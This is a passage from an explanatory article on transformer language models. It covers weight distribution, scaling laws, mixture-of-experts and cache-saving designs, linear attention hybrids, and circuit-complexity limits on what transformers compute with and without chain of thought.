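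The contributions are added together, but they are not fully independent, because each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, and the scaling depends on everything in the stream at that point. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis for simplicity. The models they analyzed also had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, which they had found much harder to understand.

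### Where the weights are

An attention layer in the 2017 base model has four 512 × 512 weight matrices, one each for queries, keys, values and output, counting all heads together. They contain $4 \times 512^2$, or about 1.05 million, weights. The feed-forward part has $2 \times 512 \times 2048$, or about 2.10 million. It therefore has two thirds of the weights in an encoder layer, ignoring small items such as the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$.

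The same calculation works for any width $d$ if the feed-forward part has $4d$ inner units. Attention has $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward part $8d^2$, so that

$$N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times d^2$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this rule to measure model size. For GPT-3 it gives $12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2$, or about 174 billion. The table of token vectors adds another 0.6 billion, bringing the total close to the published 175 billion.

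How a transformer's weights are divided between depth and width has little effect on its loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of weights.

By "attention is all you need", Vaswani and colleagues meant that a translation system could do without recurrence and without convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring positions using fixed weights. Their model still uses feed-forward layers, and attention accounts for only about 43% of the weights across all the encoder and decoder layers. Its share is half in the decoder layers, which have a second attention part for the source sentence. A plot of attention weights leaves out the feed-forward part, although trained models appear to rely on it heavily for recalling facts.

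However, a component's share of the weights does not measure its importance. Without attention, a transformer would predict the next token from only the current token and its position, no matter how many feed-forward weights it had.

Attention's share of the computation also depends on the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimates that a prediction takes about $2N$ operations to use the weights, plus $2 \times \text{layers} \times n \times d$ to compare and combine the $n$ tokens in the text. With GPT-3's maximum of 2,048 tokens, the second term is at most 1.4% of the first. With a million tokens, it would be almost seven times as large as the first.

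### Encoders and decoders

Later models often kept only one half of the 2017 encoder-decoder design. An encoder-only model such as BERT lets every token draw on the words on both sides of it, which helps with classifying or searching text. A decoder-only model such as GPT-3 keeps the causal mask and drops the attention to a separate source, so the input and output form one continuous text.

Decoder-only models had several practical advantages. BERT learns from predicting the tokens hidden during training, about 15% of the total, whereas a decoder learns from predicting every token. A decoder can also generate text, and it needs no special input format for each task. To get a translation from GPT-3, a user could write a few English phrases with their French equivalents, followed by a new English phrase, and the model would continue the pattern with no change to its weights. Its context window,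 the stretch of text it could take into account, typically had room for 10 to 100 such examples.

These advantages don't show that the decoder-only design is better at every task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, note that the field switched to decoder-only models without a rigorous comparison. They trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion weights, on 1.6 trillion tokens. The decoder-only models generally made better use of computation during pretraining. After further training to follow instructions, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks and needed considerably less computation to run. The experiment can't show whether this would hold for models a hundred times larger.

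*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* revives the term "encoder-decoder" for a different arrangement. The model's 40 layers form a single stack that processes one text with a causal mask throughout; the lower 20 are the encoder and the upper 20 the decoder. In an ordinary decoder, layer 30 computes its keys and values from the output of layer 29, so every token of a prompt must go through the whole stack. In the DeepSeek model, the upper layers compute the keys and values for distant tokens from the output of layer 20. Most of a prompt therefore goes through only the lower half, which nearly halves the computation for reading it. The end of the prompt must still go through all 40 layers, because each upper layer also attends to the most recent tokens using its own keys and values. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) adds that the arrangement doesn't by itself shrink the KV cache. DeepSeek used other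 methods for that.

### Changes inside the block

OpenAI published the number and width of GPT-3's layers, but the developers of today's leading closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly don't disclose their designs. Detailed knowledge of current designs comes from open-weight models, whose developers let others download the weights and often publish technical reports. According to *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, these models are still very similar in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. Most of the changes replace individual parts.

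**Normalization.** Many models now use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides each entry by the root mean square of all $d$ entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The $g_i$ are learned weights. This normalization takes slightly less computation and limits how large any entry can get. If a vector has 512 entries and every $g_i$ is 1, its squared entries sum to 512 after normalization, so no entry can exceed $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ in magnitude. DeepSeek relied on this bound when it chose a four-bit number format for the KV cache of V4.1-Flash.

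**Gated feed-forward layers.** The common replacement for the 2017 feed-forward formula is SwiGLU:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{swish}(xW_g) \odot xW_u\big)W_d, \qquad \text{swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish is a smooth relative of $\max(0,z)$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each inner unit now computes two numbers from the input, one of which is a gate that scales the other. Because this takes three matrices instead of two, designers often reduce the number of inner units to compensate. Multiplying the two numbers can produce extreme values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that limiting the gate to at most 10, and the other number to between −10 and 10, helped stabilize training without making the model worse.

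At two bytes per number, GPT-3's design would need 4.7 terabytes to cache the keys and values of a million-token text. Grouped-query attention shrinks this cache by using fewer sets of keys and values. In multi-head latent attention, each layer instead compresses a token's vector into a shorter one, called a latent, and stores that. Other matrices can recover separate keys and values for every head from the latent. In a 24-layer model described in *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026), each layer stores 576 numbers per token, 512 for the latent and 64 for a key that carries the rotary position information. Ordinary keys and values as wide as the model's 1,024-entry vectors would take 2,048 numbers.

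DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further by merging neighbouring tokens into single entries, sharing entries between layers and storing them at low precision. The part of its cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek-V1.

**Mixture of experts.** The largest change in the number of weights comes from replacing a layer's single feed-forward part with many, called experts, of which each token uses only a few. A small component called the router scores every expert based on the token's vector and selects the highest-scoring ones. The layer runs those experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, which has 47 billion weights but uses about 13 billion per token. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* describes every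 major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 as a mixture of experts. Smaller models often still have a single feed-forward part per layer.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. Each of its 61 layers has one expert that is always active and 384 others, from which a router picks 6 for each token. An expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or about 66 million weights, so all the experts hold about 1.55 trillion, roughly 97% of the model. In a 2017 encoder layer, the feed-forward network held two thirds of the weights. The experts' share of the weights used per token is much smaller, about 28 billion of 49 billion.

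Despite the name, developers don't assign the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, and the model selects experts separately for every token in every layer. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns experts according to the token's identity, so "to" always gets the same ones whatever the sentence is about.

Training has to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek's method gives each expert a correction that affects whether the router selects it, but not how much its output counts. After every training step, the method adjusts the correction according to how many tokens the expert received. Routing can also destabilize training. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts helped, although DeepSeek says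 it doesn't fully understand why.

Another way to add capacity is to widen the residual stream, which DeepSeek-V4 expands to four parallel vectors per token. Before each attention or feed-forward part, the model combines the four vectors into a single input of the usual size. Afterwards it mixes the four with one another and adds the part's output to them in varying proportions. Earlier versions often became numerically unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek therefore requires the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one, so that repeated mixing can't amplify the vectors.

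DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also uses a method related to older n-gram models. Alongside its 552 billion other weights, it has 196 billion in tables, where it looks up entries using the last two, three and four tokens. The model uses the context to control how much of the retrieved information enters the residual stream. Looking up a few entries takes little computation, however large the tables are.

Some models do more computation with the same weights by running layers more than once. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists GLM-5.4, announced in November 2026, which has 78 layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through 106 layer computations.

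## Why attention made very large language models possible

The 2017 base model has about 65 million weights, compared with 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The transformer made this growth practical in three ways. Training can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits graphics processors. Information can pass between any two tokens in one step. With extra computation, transformers' predictions improve faster than LSTMs' do, at least in small models.

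### Training in parallel

A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at the same time. It multiplies large matrices quickly because no entry of the result depends on any other. To compute the queries for a passage of 1,000 tokens with 512-entry vectors, a transformer multiplies a 1,000 × 512 matrix by $W^{(Q)}$. The result has 512,000 entries, and the GPU can compute them in any order.

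An LSTM also multiplies vectors by matrices, but it can't start on the second token until it has finished the first. Training on many passages at once can keep the GPU busier, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many fit, which matters most when the passages are long.

They compared several types of layer, for a text of $n$ tokens and vectors with $d$ entries:

| Type of layer | Computation | Sequential steps | Longest path between two tokens |
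|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $O(n^2 d)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Recurrent | $O(n d^2)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(n)$ |
| Convolutional, combining $k$ positions | $O(k n d^2)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(\log_k n)$ |
| Self-attention within a neighbourhood of $r$ tokens | $O(r n d)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(n/r)$ |

$O(n)$ means that a quantity grows in proportion to $n$, and $O(1)$ means that it stays the same however long the text is. By this count, attention takes less computation than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries. For a sentence of 30 tokens and 512-entry vectors, the count is about 460,000 for attention ($n^2d$) and 7.9 million for recurrence ($nd^2$). The count leaves out constant factors and the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, but it shows why the quadratic growth of attention's computation hardly mattered for translating sentences.

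The transformer was also cheap to train. These are the English-to-German results for single models:

| System | Main operation | BLEU | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | recurrence, with attention | 24.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| ConvS2S | convolution, with attention | 25.2 | $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, base | attention | 27.3 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | attention | 28.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

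The base model took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs, and the big one took three and a half days. The base model scored 2.7 points higher than GNMT with about a seventh of the computation. It also beat the best combination of several models, which scored 26.4 and took more than 20 times the computation.

These results don't show how much of the advantage came from parallel training. The computation figures for the transformers equal training time multiplied by the number of GPUs and their speed, so they reflect both the work a design requires and how efficiently it uses the hardware. The systems also came from different teams. ConvS2S had no recurrence either, yet it scored lower than the base transformer and took three times as much computation, which suggests that parallel training was not enough by itself. On the larger English-to-French dataset, ConvS2S took slightly more computation than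 GNMT, and the big transformer took less than a sixth as much as either.

Parallel processing works when the whole text is already available, as it is in training or when a model reads a prompt. The model still generates new text one step at a time. Parallelism also limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass.

### A short path between distant tokens

In a recurrent network, the training signal from a prediction has to pass through every token in between to reach an earlier word, and it can fade on the way. In a transformer, the signal can reach that word through a single attention operation. It still has to pass through the layers above and below, but the number of layers is the same whether the word is 2 or 2,000 tokens back. Vaswani and colleagues expected the shorter path to make links between distant words easier to learn.

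The LSTM language models that Khandelwal and colleagues tested made little use of text more than about 200 tokens back. A transformer can access such text directly, but it still has to learn queries and keys that pick out the right part.

### How loss falls with scale

Building a larger model is worthwhile only if it predicts better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found in 2020 that a transformer's loss falls smoothly and predictably as its size, its training data and the computation spent on it increase. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the details in 2022, in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the Chinchilla formula as

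$$L(N,D) = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} + 1.69$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the opening of a novel does not determine the name of the next character.

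GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of $0.06 + 0.25 + 1.69 = 2.00$, so the shortage of data added about four times as much to the loss as the model's limited size did. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations. A model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would reach the same predicted loss with a third of the computation.

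GPT-3 was so large relative to its data because developers then believed most extra computation should go into size. Under the 2020 rule, ten times the computation meant about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow by the same factor, about 3.2. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the error in the 2020 rule to the small size of the models studied, not counting the table of token vectors, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

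LSTMs also improve predictably with scale, but more slowly than transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They estimated that the lowest possible loss on this text was 1.9, and fitted curves to the excess loss above that minimum. According to these curves, ten times as much computation reduces the excess loss by about 19% for transformers and 14% for LSTMs.

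This difference compounds, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the amounts of computation typical of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. Earlier estimates, based on published results rather than a direct comparison, ranged from 20 to 60 times. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, so their figures exclude the additional time saved by parallel training.

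The transformer in this comparison had rotary position encoding, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, none of which were in the 2017 design, so Gundlach and colleagues also trained a version with older components. Its loss fell almost as fast, by about 19% for each tenfold increase in computation. The faster improvement therefore seems to come from something the 2017 and current designs share.

The transformers' advantage might not come from attention, or not from attention alone. They also had feed-forward parts, a residual stream and more layers than the LSTM, which had only one. Gundlach and colleagues tried a two-layer LSTM and it did worse, but they didn't test later variants designed to scale better. They also say that more extensive tuning might improve the LSTM's results, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The passages were only 128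 tokens long, so the advantage can't depend on access to text thousands of tokens back. It could still depend partly on path length, because the LSTM's training signal reached back at most 32 tokens.

Extrapolating the gap to large models is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, including the transformer, made training about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. This estimate is for a training run more than a million times as large as the smallest runs in their fit. If the difference between the two curves' exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match at the small end. Other researchers have found that transformers also scale better than LSTMs in speech modelling, while some earlier studies of other tasks found little difference between architectures.

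If the transformer's advantage does grow with scale, small experiments in 2017 would have understated it, and developers with the most computation would have gained the most from switching.

### Loss in the newest models

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their losses. OpenAI did so in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

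OpenAI tested 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and by about 14% a year after it.

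Under a scaling law with fixed coefficients, steady growth in computation would not produce this acceleration. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. Either OpenAI increased computation faster than before, or it improved its methods or data, or the measurements are misleading.

LessWrong commenter gw thinks that OpenAI was mostly catching up (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). In gw's view, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation to rule out, not as a certainty. It fits the long flat stretch in the data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being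 almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training.

Don't Worry About the Vase also raises two doubts about the measurements. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for the change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. The change could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain a drop that began in 2026.

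Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still yields improvements, but would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of time. That would show whether OpenAI used more computation or used it more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Neither company's curve shows how much attention contributed.

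### The cost of long texts

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, which hardly matters for sentences but becomes a serious problem for books. For a million tokens, each head's table of scores has a trillion entries, or half that with a causal mask. Software such as FlashAttention saves time by computing attention in blocks without storing the whole table, but the number of operations stays the same.

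The KV cache is a separate problem. It grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the model has to read it for every token it generates. Grouped-query attention and compression make the cache smaller, but it still grows as the text gets longer.

Linear attention does stop it from growing. It leaves out softmax, so that the output at position $i$ is the sum of the earlier values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. Every term contains the same query, so the model can combine the keys and values first and apply the query afterwards:

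$$\sum_{j \le i} v_j\,(k_j^{T} q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^{T}\Big)\, q_i = S_i\, q_i, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^{T}$$

The matrix $S$ replaces the cache. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) explains that each token updates this matrix without making it larger. If keys and values each have 128 entries, $S$ has 16,384 numbers however many tokens it has processed, while an ordinary head stores 256 million numbers after a million tokens. The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, which *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes as a particular advantage for models that write long chains of reasoning.

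Linear attention is a form of recurrence, with $S$ as the hidden state. Unlike an LSTM, though, it can train in parallel, because it applies no nonlinear function between one state and the next. State-space models such as Mamba use the same property. In simplified form, they update each number $h$ in their state by

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current token. Substituting the formula for $h_{t-1}$ gives

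$$h_t = a_t a_{t-1}\, h_{t-2} + (a_t b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

Two steps combine into one step of the same form, so a GPU can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 tokens instead of 1,000 steps. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) says Mamba rivals transformers at language modelling while its computation grows only linearly with sequence length. So attention isn't necessary for parallel training. The recurrent networks of 2014 were slow to train because of the kind of recurrence they used.

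### What a fixed-size state loses

A fixed-size state makes it harder to retrieve one item exactly from a long text. Suppose a linear attention head has stored the value $v_A$ under the key $(1,0)$ and $v_B$ under $(0,1)$. The query $(1,0)$ then returns exactly $v_A$. If the head next stores $v_C$ under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same query returns $v_A + 0.6\,v_C$. Making the query ten times as large doesn't reduce the share of $v_C$ in the result, because it multiplies both terms by ten.

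Ordinary attention can separate the two. With the query $(10,0)$, and without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores of the three tokens are 10, 0 and 6, so softmax gives $v_A$ about 98% of the weight. The model can pick out one value later because the cache keeps every key and value separately.

Longer keys leave room for more items, but at most 128 keys with 128 entries each can be at right angles to one another. Beyond that, new items generally interfere with old ones. More elaborate versions manage the space better. Kimi Linear, a model from Moonshot, uses gates and a coefficient that sets how strongly new information affects the state, as *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes. But no update rule can remove the limit. A computer stores each number with finite precision, so a state of fixed size has a finite number of possible settings.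 Because there are more possible long texts than settings, some different texts must produce the same state. A model with only that state to work from can't reproduce all of them correctly.

This argument leaves open how often the problem arises in practice. Summarizing a report doesn't require its exact wording, but copying a password from page 40 does. Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTMs had lost the word order of distant text, but newer designs use their state differently, so we can't infer from that result where the newer designs begin to fail.

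### Local, sparse and hybrid models

Attention also takes less computation if each token attends to only some of the others. A sliding window covers just the most recent tokens, so the model can discard older keys and values. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, moving up to one window's length per layer, but the path is longer again and exact details may be lost along the way. Other forms of sparse attention select relevant tokens from anywhere in the text. The model then combines fewer values, but it must still store the keys and values of any token that a later query might need.

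Many recent models mix cheap layers with some full-attention layers. *HySparse* (2026) lists several families of these hybrids. Nemotron and Jamba combine attention with Mamba layers, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use linear attention, and GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 use sliding windows, which in such models can be as short as 128 tokens. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) gives the proportions for some large open-weight models:

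| Model | Type of cheap layer | Cheap layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | linear attention | 3 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | sliding window | 5 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | linear attention | 7 |

In a model with three linear layers for every full one, only a quarter of the layers have a growing cache, which cuts the cache's size by about 75%. In Ring-2.5-1T, only an eighth of the layers have one, and the remaining keys and values are compressed, which together make the cache about 36 times smaller. With a text of 32,000 tokens, MiMo-V2-Flash produced cache data at 4.66 gigabits per second, compared with 59.93 for MiniMax-M2.5, a model without such a mixture. This matters when one group of machines reads the prompt and sends the cache to another group that writes the answer.

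Hybrids can also generate text faster. *Exact Linear Attention* reports that with a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per generated token, while a model using multi-head latent attention in every layer took 11.48.

Moonshot's tests suggest that these savings need not make a model worse. According to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference*, Kimi Linear outperformed full attention, and three linear layers per full layer gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency. But the model still needed its full-attention layers to pass information across the whole text, as one would expect if linear layers can handle much of language modelling but can't reliably retrieve exact details from far back.

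A strong large model therefore does not seem to need full attention in every layer. It is less clear whether a model could do without it entirely, since all the hybrids in the table keep some. Not all developers have settled on hybrids. MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of MiniMax-01 but returned to full attention for M2.5.

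## What a transformer can and cannot compute

Processing all tokens at once speeds up training but limits how many sequential steps a calculation can have. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so in one pass it can carry out 96 rounds of attention and feed-forward processing, each using the results of the round before. A longer text adds positions to process in parallel but no more rounds, whereas an LSTM takes another step for every token.

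### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple gates to find out which problems cannot be solved in a fixed number of rounds. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

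TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$. Parity, the problem of deciding whether an input has an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰. One level of majority gates can test, for every $k$, whether the input has at least $k$ 1s, because adding constant inputs to a gate shifts its threshold. The next levels pick out the cases with exactly $k$ 1s for each odd $k$, and an OR gate combines them. A longer input needs more gates but no more levels. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that TC⁰ also includes multiplication, division and sorting.

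One pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch the proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a circuit of fixed depth and stacks these circuits. The circuit for attention needs majority gates because attention averages over $n$ positions.

The result assumes the model's numbers have about $\log n$ bits of precision, which is enough to count the $n$ positions in the text (20 bits for a million tokens). If the number of bits stays constant while the text grows, a head can't spread its attention evenly over the whole text, because a share of $1/n$ eventually rounds to zero. The transformer then falls into AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and provably can't compute parity or majority.

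### Following five objects

Suppose objects A to E stand in places 1 to 5, and a text lists a series of swaps. Swapping places 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE. Swapping places 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, and swapping 3 and 5 gives BCEDA. If the first two swaps come in the opposite order, the result is CAEDB. The final arrangement therefore depends on the order of the swaps, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough to work it out. Counting would be enough for a light that someone keeps switching on and off.

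The obvious method is to update the arrangement after every swap, which takes $n$ consecutive steps for $n$ swaps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combines neighbouring pairs of those, and so on. Five objects have only 120 possible rearrangements, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every combination of two. This method takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Because the number of rounds grows, though slowly, with the number of swaps, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every length.

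A cleverer method probably could not manage with a fixed number. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs and a depth proportional to $\log n$. A TC⁰ circuit for the five objects would therefore make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class, and most theorists believe they differ. With four objects or fewer, the problem is in TC⁰, because the rearrangements break down into stages that a circuit can compute by counting.

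### What written steps add

A model can get around the limit by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Within a single pass, a result computed in layer 40 can affect only layers 41 to 96. If the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the next pass at layer 1. To follow the five objects, the model can write the new arrangement after each swap, so each pass has to make only one update. For 1,000 swaps, this gives GPT-3's design at least 1,000 passes, or 96,000 consecutive layers.

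How much a chain adds depends on its length. The following results, most of which Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, assume $\log n$ precision:

| Length of chain for an input of $n$ tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $n$ | The five-object problem and all others that need only a fixed number of states, but none that take a computer much more than $n^2$ steps |
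| A fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of $n$ |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The result for chains proportional to $n$ comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives another explanation of why long chains help. With $T$ written steps, a transformer can compute anything a circuit of $T$ gates can, even at constant precision, roughly by writing down the output of one gate at a time.

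The results in the last two rows rely on a transformer imitating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. A transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so it writes a record of the machine's steps. To read the current symbol, it adds up all the earlier movements to work out where the machine is on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step.

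*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that longer chains are more powerful. For instance, chains of about $n^{1.01}$ steps can solve problems that chains of about $n$ steps can't. A chain of $r$ steps can imitate about $r$ steps of a Turing machine, while a Turing machine needs roughly $r^2$ steps to imitate the chain. Turing machines provably solve more problems when they have more time, so a much longer chain must also solve more. The proof extends this to slightly longer chains by contradiction. If a slight increase in length added nothing, then adding filler to the inputs shows that the next slight increase would also add nothing, and so on up to lengths where a gain is certain.

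### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Writing a chain of thought token by token is slow. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied two faster alternatives in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*.

Padding adds blank tokens to the input. Because these are fixed in advance, the model processes them all in the same pass, which allows more parallel computation but no additional consecutive steps. If the number of blanks can grow as any fixed power of the input length $n$, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Researchers already knew that such a transformer could solve only problems in TC⁰, but not that it could solve all of them. In the proof, the blanks serve as storage. To evaluate a logical formula with $k$ variables that each stand for a position in the text, the model uses $n^k$ blanks, one for every combination of positions, and works out one level of the formula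 per layer.

The other is looping, which runs a block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. A padded transformer that repeats a block about $\log n$ times can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, where circuits may have depth proportional to $\log n$. This is enough for the five objects. With $(\log n)^d$ repetitions, the class is TC$^d$. Allowing any fixed $d$ gives NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. The repeated layers in GLM-5.4 don't have this effect, because the number of repetitions doesn't grow with the input's length.

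These exact results are for a slightly idealized transformer, in which each head attends only to the token with the highest score, or averages over the tokens that tie for it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that attempts to make padding useful in practice have had mixed results.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes earlier work as showing that looping can do at least as much as a chain of thought with the same number of iterations. With only about $\log n$ iterations, looping can do more if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. A loop passes on the full vector at every position, while each step of a chain passes on only one token.

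### What training finds

Proofs that a transformer can solve a problem usually rely on weights constructed by hand, which training may never find. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers trained on single tasks and of large language models. Predictions that a task was hard were right much more often than predictions that a task was easy. For instance, parity is in TC⁰, but the small transformers couldn't even fit their training examples. Altabaa and colleagues therefore blame training rather than a limit on what the architecture can express. The large pretrained models behaved differently from the small ones, so the architecture alone doesn't explain what they can do.

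Some positive results do cover training. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, can teach a one-layer transformer to track states by writing a chain of thought. Their tasks include a version of the five-object problem. They describe their result as the first proof that training can find a solution to a problem believed to lie outside TC⁰.

A model trained on short problems doesn't always solve longer ones. It can solve much longer ones when exactly one action leads from any given state to any other. On a dial with six positions, for example, only a turn of two places gets from 1 to 3. In another task, the model tracks one of five objects as they are rearranged, and 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move an object from place 2 to place 4. There, the model can only handle problems a constant factor longer than its training examples. According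 to Huang and colleagues, when many actions have the same effect on the tracked object, irrelevant parts of the text draw attention away from the step the model needs next.

Further training on the model's own output can overcome this. The model solves problems of a length it can already handle, trains on the chains it wrote, and can then solve problems twice as long. Repeating this extends the range up to the maximum length in the theory. Experiments with small transformers agreed with both predictions. The proofs are for a single layer without position encoding, so they don't show how far the chains of a large model will generalize.

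### Do these limits show that models don't reason?

One could argue from these results that language models don't reason, because a transformer can't follow five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, and anything capable of reasoning could do so.

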